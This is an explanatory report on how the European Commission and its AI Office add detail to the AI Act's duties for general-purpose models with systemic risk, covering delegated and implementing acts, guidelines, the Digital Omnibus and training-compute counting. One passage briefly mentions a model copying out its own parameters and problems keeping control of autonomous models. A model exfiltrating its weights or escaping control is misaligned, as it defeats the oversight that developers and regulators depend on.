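# How the European AI Office writes rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

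## What the AI Office is and which duties need filling in

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as recruitment tools or chatbots, and sorts them by the risk of their use. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build many such products, and places the heaviest duties on the companies that provide the most capable ones. The Act states these duties briefly and leaves most of the detail to the European Commission, the EU's executive, where a unit called the AI Office handles it.

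The duties take up four lettered points in the AI Act's *Article 55*. The provider of a model with systemic risk (roughly, the company that puts one of the most advanced models on the EU market) must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and carry out and document adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave;
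- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

That text alone is not enough to run a compliance programme, because it doesn't specify a testing protocol, the number of days allowed for reporting an incident, or a scale for judging whether security is adequate.

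The Act's definition of "serious incident" also leaves a gap. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 uses the same term for *models*. In its published answers to companies' questions, the Commission applies the list to models and adds a category that is not in the definition, serious cybersecurity breaches. These include theft of the model's parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model) and cases where the model itself copies them out. The Commission includes such breaches because they bear on the duties to mitigate risk and to secure the model. This reading is sensible,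 but it was published on a web page and no legislature voted on it.

The Act also leaves unclear when the duties begin. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from development. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, treats some duties as applying during the development of any model that a company intends to release. The AI Office expects to begin discussions with providers early in that phase.

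### Which models and which companies

A general-purpose AI model is one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. It becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The European Commission concedes that the definition of a general-purpose model lists general factors but no specific criteria that a company could check its own model against, and its 2025 guidelines add a numerical criterion.

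The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free. It can be based anywhere. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, so an employer who buys staff licences for an existing model is not its provider. A firm that builds someone else's model into its own software may have duties under the Act's rules on systems, but it does not usually take on the duties of the model's provider.

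The Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. It is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, one that can spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's examples are a model that lowers the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, and problems keeping control of autonomous models.

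High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This standard rises as the technology advances, so a model at the frontier one year may be behind it two years later. The Commission accepts that the class of models with systemic risk will change for this reason, and also as society adapts to more capable models. A model enters the class either by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), or by being designated by the Commission.

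The result is two tiers of duties. The first, set out in *Article 53* of the European Commission's consolidated text, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. These providers must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content using the AI Office's template. Providers established outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, are exempt from keeping the technical documentation and from giving information to companies that build on the model.

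The second tier of duties, set out in Article 55, applies in addition to the first. Providers of models with systemic risk must meet these duties even if they release the model as open source, and they also lose the Article 53 exemption for open-source models. The Commission explains that safeguards are harder to apply and easier for others to remove after an open release, so the provider may need to assess and mitigate the risks beforehand.

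The tiers also differ in how much detail the legislators specified. Much of Article 53 concerns documents, and two annexes list their minimum contents. Article 55 requires judgements about danger and adequacy, and none of its four points refers to an annex.

### An office inside the Commission

The European Commission set up the AI Office before the formal vote on the AI Act. Negotiators for Parliament and Council reached political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024, so that preparations could start as soon as possible. It placed the Office in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department for digital policy, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan.

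The AI Office is quite unlike an EU agency such as the European Medicines Agency. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out that the Office has no legal personality of its own. They compare three possible designs: a unit within the Commission, an agency at arm's length, and a hybrid of the two. They consider the hybrid the most robust, but class the Office as mainly a unit within the Commission.

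Article 3(47) defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. A provider that reports a serious incident to the AI Office is therefore legally reporting to the Commission, and a company that wants to contest a binding decision must challenge an act of the Commission before the EU courts.

Under the 2024 Decision, the Office helps to prepare Commission decisions, delegated and implementing acts, guidelines and requests for technical standards. It also facilitates codes of practice, develops tools for evaluating models and investigates possible infringements. The Commission adopts any binding measures, and Novelli and colleagues write that the Office issues no binding decisions on its own.

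The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, has made the wording more confusing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), as it is formally called, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over certain AI *systems*, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and refers to the Office itself adopting decisions and imposing fines. But the Omnibus did not change Article 3(47), so these decisions and fines are also acts of the Commission. The Commission already had exclusive competence over general-purpose *models*, and national authorities do not enforce the duties that apply to them.

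Novelli and colleagues object that outsiders can see little of this arrangement. If the Office's contribution to a binding act stays hidden inside a department, people affected by the act will find it harder to learn the reasons for it and to contest it. Novelli and colleagues therefore emphasize public records of committee work and the explanatory memoranda that accompany delegated acts. They were writing in September 2024, before the guidelines or the Code of Practice existed, so their concern is about structure rather than any particular text. The mandate gives this concern some force, because the European Commission charged the same office with enforcing the rules and with supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI, partly for the sake of European competitiveness.

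### Four ways of adding detail

A **delegated act** amends the law or adds to it. The European Parliament and Council give the Commission this power only for non-essential elements, and either of them can block the resulting act. Once in force, a delegated act binds everyone within its scope, as the Act itself does. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the compute threshold, revise the criteria for designating models, update the documentation annexes and set methods for measuring a model's energy consumption. The list of delegated powers, which Parliament and Council restated in the Omnibus, does not include Article 55. The Commission can therefore use a delegated act to change who has the four duties, but not to specify what those duties involve.

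An **implementing act** sets uniform conditions for applying the law without changing it. A committee of member-state representatives checks the Commission's draft. These acts are also binding and, depending on their content, can bind companies, member states or the Commission in its own procedures. The Commission had to use one to set up the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It may also use them to issue common rules for the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, but only if no code of practice was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. A code now exists and the Commission has assessed it as adequate, so neither condition holds.

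**Guidelines** set out how the Commission reads the law and intends to enforce it. They do not bind providers or courts. A company may follow a different reading and defend it before the Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the Act is final. Few companies will want to, because the Commission also opens investigations. Guidelines are best suited to questions the definitions leave open, such as when a model is general enough to count as general-purpose or when a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider.

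**Codes of practice and harmonised standards** describe concrete measures that a provider can take. Both are voluntary. European standardisation organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume it complies with the duties the standard covers. A code carries no such presumption. Article 55 of the AI Act only lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, and the European Parliament and Council described the legal effect of codes as "limited" when they abolished the Commission's power to approve them by implementing act. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

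These instruments can overlap on a single point. For example, providers must document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models, and the European Commission may set the method of calculation by delegated act. Until it does, the Commission says, a form in the Code of Practice offers guidance. In March 2025 the Commission also said that a code should not cover the Act's key definitions, the thresholds for systemic risk, the AI Office's enforcement methods, or fines and liability.

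### When the duties apply

| Date | Effect for general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For the first year, providers had binding duties that the European Commission had no power to enforce. The Commission said it would use the year for technical exchanges and would regard a provider not yet fully in line with the Code as acting in good faith. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require corrective measures up to a recall from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems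 to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for models.

The last date in the table, August 2027, can also apply to new releases. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a release with a new name may have until then to comply if the provider first marketed a version from that run before August 2025. Outsiders cannot always tell which releases qualify, since this may depend on training details that the company has not published.

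## The powers to adopt binding rules, and which have been used

The AI Act gives the European Commission eight powers to adopt binding rules that affect general-purpose AI models, four through delegated acts and four through implementing acts. A ninth power, to approve codes of practice, was removed in July 2026. By December 2026 the Commission had used three of the eight. All three concern institutions and procedure: an expert panel, the conduct of model evaluations and the steps that lead to a fine.

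| Provision | Type | What the Commission can do with it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | Delegated | Change the compute threshold of 10^25 operations; add benchmarks and indicators of high-impact capabilities | Unused; on the Commission's list for review in 2026 |
| Article 52(4) | Delegated | Specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII for designating individual models | Unused |
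| Article 53(5) | Delegated | Fix methods for measuring what providers document, above all training compute and energy use | Unused |
| Article 53(6) | Delegated | Amend Annexes XI and XII, which list the contents of providers' documentation | Unused |
| Article 56(9) | Implementing | Set common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55, if there is no adequate code of practice | Unused; condition not met |
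| Article 68(1) | Implementing | Set up the scientific panel of independent experts | Used: Implementing Regulation 2025/454, March 2025 |
| Article 92(6) | Implementing | Lay down how the Commission evaluates models and selects outside experts to help | Used: Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, July 2026 |
| Article 101(6) | Implementing | Lay down the procedure and safeguards for fining providers of models | Used: the same regulation of July 2026 |
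| Article 56(6), old version | Implementing | Approve a code of practice and give it general validity in the EU | Abolished on 27 July 2026; no approval on record |

"Unused" here means that no act under the power is on the public record. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online text of the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives the original threshold. A delegated act that the Commission notified after early September could have taken effect by 5 December only if Parliament and Council had both shortened their time to object.

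### What the powers can reach

The Commission has used only the three powers that the Act unconditionally requires it to use: those to set up the panel, lay down arrangements for evaluations and lay down safeguards for fines. The Act empowers the Commission to act on the designation criteria, the measurement methods and the annexes, but does not require it to. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts, but only "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, and in practice the Commission judges when that is.

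None of the four delegated powers covers the duties in Article 55. The Commission could not, for example, use a delegated act to make every provider of a model with systemic risk hire an outside laboratory, before release, to check whether the model helps people make biological weapons. It could use Article 51(3) or 52(4) to change which companies have Article 55 duties, and Article 53(6) to make providers write down more about whatever tests they ran.

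Short of new legislation, common rules under Article 56(9) are the only instrument that might set binding rules on Article 55 for all providers at once. The Commission cannot adopt them while an adequate code exists, so the voluntary Code of Practice blocks this route. Harmonised standards are voluntary too. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, reports that as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission could still bring an enforcement case against a single company over Article 55.

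Some important Commission acts are neither delegated nor implementing acts. The Commission designates a model as having systemic risk by plain decision, which Parliament cannot veto and member states do not vote on. Its original proposal for the Digital Omnibus would also have let it trigger the rules for high-risk systems early by decision. According to material on the website of the Council of the EU, the Commission reasoned that such a decision would neither amend nor supplement the Act, as a delegated act does, nor set uniform conditions for implementing it, as an implementing act does.

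### What the Digital Omnibus left alone

Parliament and Council had a chance to change these powers in 2026, when they adopted the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is the first substantive amendment to the AI Act, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026). The Omnibus is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply.

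Most of its 43 amending points concern AI systems and the authorities that supervise them. Parliament and Council did not amend Articles 51 to 55, Annexes XI to XIII, or the articles on the scientific panel, model evaluations, the committee procedure and fines for model providers. The main change for general-purpose models was that they removed the approval power in Article 56(6). They also added a sentence entitling the AI Office to adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

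The Omnibus added two delegated powers to the AI Act, both about high-risk systems. One lets the Commission limit requirements that duplicate other EU product law, and the Commission must use it by 2 August 2027. Parliament and Council restated the four older powers over general-purpose models in the same article but set no deadline for using them. Haste in the original negotiations no longer fully explains the gap around Article 55, since Parliament and Council have now revisited the delegated powers without closing it. But the Omnibus was a simplification law, and its drafters were mostly trying to rescue the timetable for high-risk systems, so leaving the gap open doesn't amount to endorsing it.

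### How a delegated act becomes law

Article 97 of the European Union's AI Act sets out the procedure. The Commission must first consult experts designated by each member state, but their advice is not binding. Once it adopts a delegated act, the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time, and they have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. Either can also block the act by objecting, but neither can amend it. Under the EU treaties, an objection requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council.

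No delegated act exists for these models, so this example uses hypothetical dates. The Commission consults national experts in early 2027 on a method for calculating energy consumption, then adopts the act and notifies it to Parliament and the Council on 1 March. They have until 1 June to object. In May, Parliament asks for more time, which moves the deadline to 1 September. If Parliament objects on 10 July, the act never enters into force, even if the Council supports it. If both institutions instead tell the Commission in April that they will not object, the act can enter into force without waiting for the deadline. With the full extension, the act would enter into force after 2 August 2027, the date by which models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply with the AI Act. To be sure of meeting that date, the Commission would have to notify the act by about the start of February.

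Parliament and the Council gave the Commission these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must send them a report nine months before that period ends, around the start of November 2028. The powers continue for another five years without a vote unless either institution opposes the extension by about the start of May 2029. Either institution can also revoke a power at any time, but this does not affect acts already in force.

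All of these checks are meant to stop the Commission from doing too much. The Commission has not yet used its delegated powers over general-purpose models, and Article 97 gives Parliament and Council no way to make it do so. They could sue the Commission for failing to act. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14, 2015), the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by not adopting delegated acts with criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals. But the law in that case set a deadline, which the Commission had missed by two years. Under Article 51(3), a claimant would have to prove that an update had become "necessary", and for the other three powers it's hard to see what duty the Commission would have breached.

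### How an implementing act becomes law

Under Article 98 of the AI Act, implementing acts go through the "examination procedure" set out in Regulation (EU) No 182/2011, the EU's general law on committees that review the Commission's draft implementing acts. The committee has one representative from each member state. A Commission official chairs it but has no vote. The Commission submits a draft, members may propose changes, and the committee votes by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

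If the committee votes in favour, the Commission must adopt the act. If it votes against, the Commission cannot adopt that draft and must either revise it or take it to an appeal committee, also made up of member-state representatives. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually adopt the draft, but not if a simple majority of members opposes it or if it concerns one of a few sensitive subjects, including the protection of human health or safety. Member states could well invoke health or safety against common rules under Article 56(9), since the Act defines systemic risk to include harm to public health and safety.

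Parliament has much less influence over an implementing act than over a delegated act. It can declare that a draft exceeds the Commission's implementing powers. The Commission must then review the draft but may keep it unchanged.

The regulation on evaluations and fines shows how long adopting such an act takes. On 2 December 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission was preparing a single act on enforcement procedures and that national officials would discuss them on 15 December (Bertuzzi, *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission*, 2025). The public could comment on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026 (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the draft only determined how the Commission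 would act when it suspected a violation and created no new substantive duties for providers. The final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), is dated 20 July and records that its measures accord with the committee's opinion. It appeared in the Official Journal the next day.

The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the online edition of the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission therefore had no detailed procedural rules in force for the first eight days of its enforcement powers. This gap did no visible harm, but a delegated act would have left a much longer one. If the Commission had adopted one on 20 July, the objection period alone would have run to 20 October, or to January 2027 with an extension.

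### The unused powers over documentation

Annex XI lists the technical documentation that a provider keeps for the AI Office and national authorities. It includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, its training data, the computing resources used in training and its "known or estimated" energy consumption. Annex XII lists what the provider must tell companies that build on the model, such as the uses the provider permits, the inputs the model can take and the technical means needed to integrate it.

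Article 53(5) allows the Commission to prescribe how providers measure and calculate these figures, so that the documentation is comparable and verifiable. A common method would help with the energy figure, for example. The annex requires the energy consumption "of the model" but does not specify whether this covers only the training run or also cooling, abandoned experiments and the electricity used to answer customers. Two honest providers with similar models could therefore report very different numbers. A provider that does not know its consumption may estimate it from its computing resources, so any error in the compute figure carries over to the energy figure.

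The Commission has covered both subjects in non-binding instruments, compute in its 2025 guidelines and energy through the form in the Code of Practice. This is probably why it seems in no hurry to adopt binding rules. The drawback is that a provider using another method breaks no binding rule on measurement. If the AI Office disputes the provider's figure, they will have to argue over what the annex itself requires, and it contains little detail on measurement.

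Article 53(6) goes further by letting the Commission change the lists themselves "in light of evolving technological developments". An obvious candidate for change is the compute requirement in Annex XI, which covers the compute used to train a model but not the compute it uses when answering. The latter has become much more important now that models reason at length before they reply.

The second part of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires the provider to describe its evaluation strategies and results, its adversarial testing, any adaptations such as fine-tuning, and how its software components fit together. Under Article 53(6), the Commission could require much more detail, such as the hours testers spent on each risk or every test the model failed. This is as close as a delegated act can get to the duties in Article 55. The provider would still choose its own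 tests, but if it tested little, it would have to document that for the authority that can fine it.

### The Commission's priorities for 2026

In February 2026 the Commission ranked the secondary legislation it still had to write under the AI Act. It did not publish the list, but MLex saw it and reported on 11 February that the priorities were procedural rules for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for new AI systems) and the AI Office's role in market surveillance (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). The Commission had "de-prioritized" other items, including the criteria for designating models with systemic risk and the method for estimating energy consumption.

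LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of the same report, adds that the enforcement procedure came first on the list of priorities, which also included a review of the compute threshold, and that codes of practice were among the items "de-prioritised". LexisNexis cautioned that it was unclear whether this meant the Commission would adopt nothing on those subjects in 2026.

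The Commission's actions have matched the list fairly well. It adopted the enforcement procedure in July, and by December it had published nothing binding on designation criteria or energy. The entry on codes of practice is harder to interpret, because a code is not secondary legislation. It most likely refers to the implementing acts with which the Commission could at that time approve a code. If so, the Commission shelved the approval power five months before Parliament and Council abolished it.

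The order of work is easy to defend because the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and a fine imposed without settled procedural rights would have been easy to challenge in court. None of the shelved items had a deadline. The threshold, however, was on the priority list and still did not change. Experts and national governments had urged an update, but two months after the list, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to one.

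### What the treaties reserve for the legislature

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits the Commission's use of these powers. Article 290 allows the legislature to delegate power only over "non-essential elements" of a law, and requires it to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. Article 291 covers implementing acts, whose content is more restricted. Martin Ebers's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) cites settled Court of Justice case law that an implementing act may neither amend nor supplement the law, even in its non-essential elements.

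In *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012), a case about surveillance of the EU's sea borders, the Court held that rules are "essential" if adopting them requires political choices that fall to the legislature because they involve weighing conflicting interests. Serious interference with fundamental rights can also make a rule essential.

Parliament and Council may not have made those choices for general-purpose models. "Systemic risk" determines which companies have the heaviest duties and what they must guard against, yet the Act's definition ranges from public health to "society as a whole". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls the concept a proxy for uncertainty about what these models may do. Carey argues that the definition of high-impact capabilities is circular because it measures the most advanced models against the most advanced models. The compute threshold does not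 show which risks the law is meant to prevent. In Carey's view, the legislature postponed the real decision.

Combined with that, the Commission's powers make the objection look serious. The Commission can move the threshold and rewrite the designation criteria by delegated act, and it can designate a model by simple decision. It also publishes the guidelines on how to read the definitions and judges whether the Code is adequate. If the concept has little content of its own, the Commission is supplying that content, including the essential elements.

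Carey does not go quite this far. He regards delegated acts as a normal tool of EU law and worries more that private companies will end up defining systemic risk through the Code and their own risk assessments. He also expected the Commission to use its power over the threshold often, because training compute was growing so fast. It has not done so, which weakens the idea that the Commission is remaking the law through delegated acts.

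The usual reply to the legal objection is that Parliament and the Council wanted flexibility. Recital 173, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the delegation on the ground that the framework must be adaptable "where necessary". A fixed list of dangerous capabilities written in 2023 would have become outdated. This is a good argument for the policy, but it only partly answers the legal objection, because the treaty forbids the legislature to delegate essential elements even when it wants to.

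Parliament and Council settled the main political questions themselves. They decided that the most capable models carry extra duties, named the interests to protect, wrote the four duties and capped the fines. They also tied changes to the threshold to technical developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Raising the threshold because training has become cheaper fits comfortably within that limit. Rewriting Annex XIII so that popularity alone made a model a systemic risk would be much more doubtful, because it would change the purpose of the category. The powers themselves are probably lawful, and a challenge to a particular use of them would have a better chance.

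The EU courts can annul even a delegated act that looks technical. In *Dyson v Commission* (T-544/13 RENV, 2018), the General Court annulled a delegated regulation on energy labels for vacuum cleaners. The Commission had prescribed tests with an empty dust container, but the law required information on energy consumption during use, which the Court treated as an essential element. A method for calculating the energy consumption of AI models under Article 53(5) could face a similar challenge if it left out a large part of what the annex requires.

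Common rules under Article 56(9) would be the most exposed to legal challenge, because they would be an implementing act, which cannot add to the law. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13, 2014), the Court accepted that an implementing act may provide further detail if it respects the law's general aims and is necessary or appropriate for carrying it out. But Article 55 is so brief that almost any concrete testing requirement might count either as detail or as a new duty. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, as saying that many of the most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation.

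Ebers argued for a strict reading in April 2025, when a draft of the Code required providers to obtain outside assessments of their models before release. In his view, Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not require an outsider to do it, so the Commission would exceed its implementing powers if it approved the draft unchanged. The Commission no longer has that approval power, but his reasoning applies equally to common rules. However, Article 56(9) expressly allows those rules to cover the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, which suggests that Parliament and the Council expected them to be fairly specific. A binding order to hire an outside laboratory for biological-weapons tests would require the Court to decide whether the strict reading is correct, and the Commission could lose.

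## The 2025 guidelines: which models are covered and how training compute is counted

The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, C(2025) 5045, on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the obligations began to apply. The guidelines cover which models are general-purpose, who counts as their provider, which open-source releases are exempt and how the Commission plans to enforce the rules. An annex explains how to count training compute. The guidelines do not bind providers, but apart from the Act's own threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), they contain the main numbers a company can use to work out whether Articles 53 and 55 apply to it.

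In April 2025 the Commission published a working paper, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), for a month of public comment. Parliament and Council did not change the Act between the working paper and the final guidelines, so where the two texts differ, the Commission was choosing between readings it thought the Act allowed.

### The test for a general-purpose model

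Under the guidelines' "indicative criterion", a model should count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text. The Commission and the AI Office wanted a criterion that a small company could check quickly. The Commission had decided that it could not list the tasks a general-purpose model must perform, and the AI Office considered benchmarks too immature to classify models reliably.

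The Commission based the threshold of 10^23 FLOP on recital 98 of the Act, an explanatory passage under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. It looked at eight existing models of roughly that size and found that this amount of training compute was typical. The threshold matches the billion-parameter criterion only loosely. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

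A model can also meet the criterion without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting it, though the Commission expects both to be exceptional. Most of its examples are of models that fall outside the rules:

| Hypothetical model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model trained on a broad range of web data | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
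| Text model that cannot perform a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes, it generates text | No, if it does only this well |
| Songs with lyrics, from text prompts | 10^24 | Yes, it generates speech | No, if it does only this well |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes, according to the Commission | No, if it does only this well |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No, if it does only this well |
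| Weather patterns or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No, if it does only this well |

The image example seems to be left over from the working paper. A model that sharpens existing pictures does not generate images from text, so it should fail the final criterion, though the result is the same either way.

The AI Office's working paper had proposed a threshold ten times lower, at 10^22 FLOP, for any model that could generate text or images. It based that figure on four models whose training compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later explained that some of these models did not represent those the Act is meant to cover, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The AI Office had also said that a coding-only model above the threshold might not be covered if its provider showed that its abilities were narrow, but the final text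 omits this example.

*EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, notes that a "rebuttable presumption" became an "indicative criterion". The new wording suits a non-binding document better, because the Commission cannot shift the burden of proof to providers at 10^23 FLOP merely by publishing guidelines. The legislature did shift it at 10^25 FLOP, where Article 51(2) creates a presumption that a provider must produce evidence to rebut.

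### What counts as training compute

For a model without systemic risk, training compute means only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To find out whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, the provider must calculate a broader, cumulative figure, which as a general rule should include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

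| Activity | Counted towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming that serve only to diagnose problems | No |
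| Failed or exploratory experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |

If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100, since it needed them all to find the ten.

The rules prevent some ways of avoiding the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four techniques for building a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model answers. The first three mostly start from existing weights, and the Commission counts the compute used to train those weights. It does not count the compute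 a model uses to answer, and *Beyond Training* finds that the Act's threshold regime does not address it. A company can therefore make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer without moving closer to the 10^25 threshold.

The counting rules only partly cover distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller model's total, although the compute used to generate private training data with it apparently does. A small model could gain much of a frontier model's ability this way and stay far below the threshold.

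### Two ways to estimate it

A provider can estimate compute from its hardware. It multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and the average share of that speed they achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

The other method counts the operations that training requires. For large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token, the Commission accepts a standard approximation based on the number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D):

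C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

For a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold for systemic risk. The hardware method should give a similar figure. Training on 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation would take about 66 days, and multiplying these four numbers, with time in seconds, again gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

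That covers pre-training only. Suppose the same model then generates 2 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, and the company keeps 200 billion of them for further training. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, so this step adds about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the kept tokens adds another 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total rises to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and most of the increase comes from generating text that the company discards.

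The short formula can give the wrong result for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In the working paper, the AI Office defined P as the parameters active in each pass. The Commission changed this to total parameters but limited the formula to dense models, so developers of other models have to count the operations their model performs. If only 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active at a time, training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold, while a dense model of the same total size trained on the same number of tokens would exceed it.

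Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, as long as they document their assumptions. The AI Office had originally proposed to accept only approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The wider margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training ends, but it matters near the 10^25 FLOP threshold: a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could actually have used 1.17 × 10^25. Outsiders would struggle to catch an error of that size, or a deliberate understatement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute-based regimes has an independent technical means of verifying the compute developers report.

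### One model, and the companies that modify it

The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, and counts all the provider's later versions from that run as the same model, however much compute they take. The provider must keep one set of documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. Under the working paper, the AI Office would have treated a large enough modification by the original developer as a new model. The final approach is simpler, but it lets even heavily retrained versions of an older model keep the August 2027 deadline.

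A company that modifies another company's model can become a provider itself. This depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large.

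If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. Oddly, a company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the example model is not its provider under the criterion if the developer has disclosed the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP figure, but becomes one if the developer has kept it secret and the company cannot estimate it. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for the figure in their contracts.

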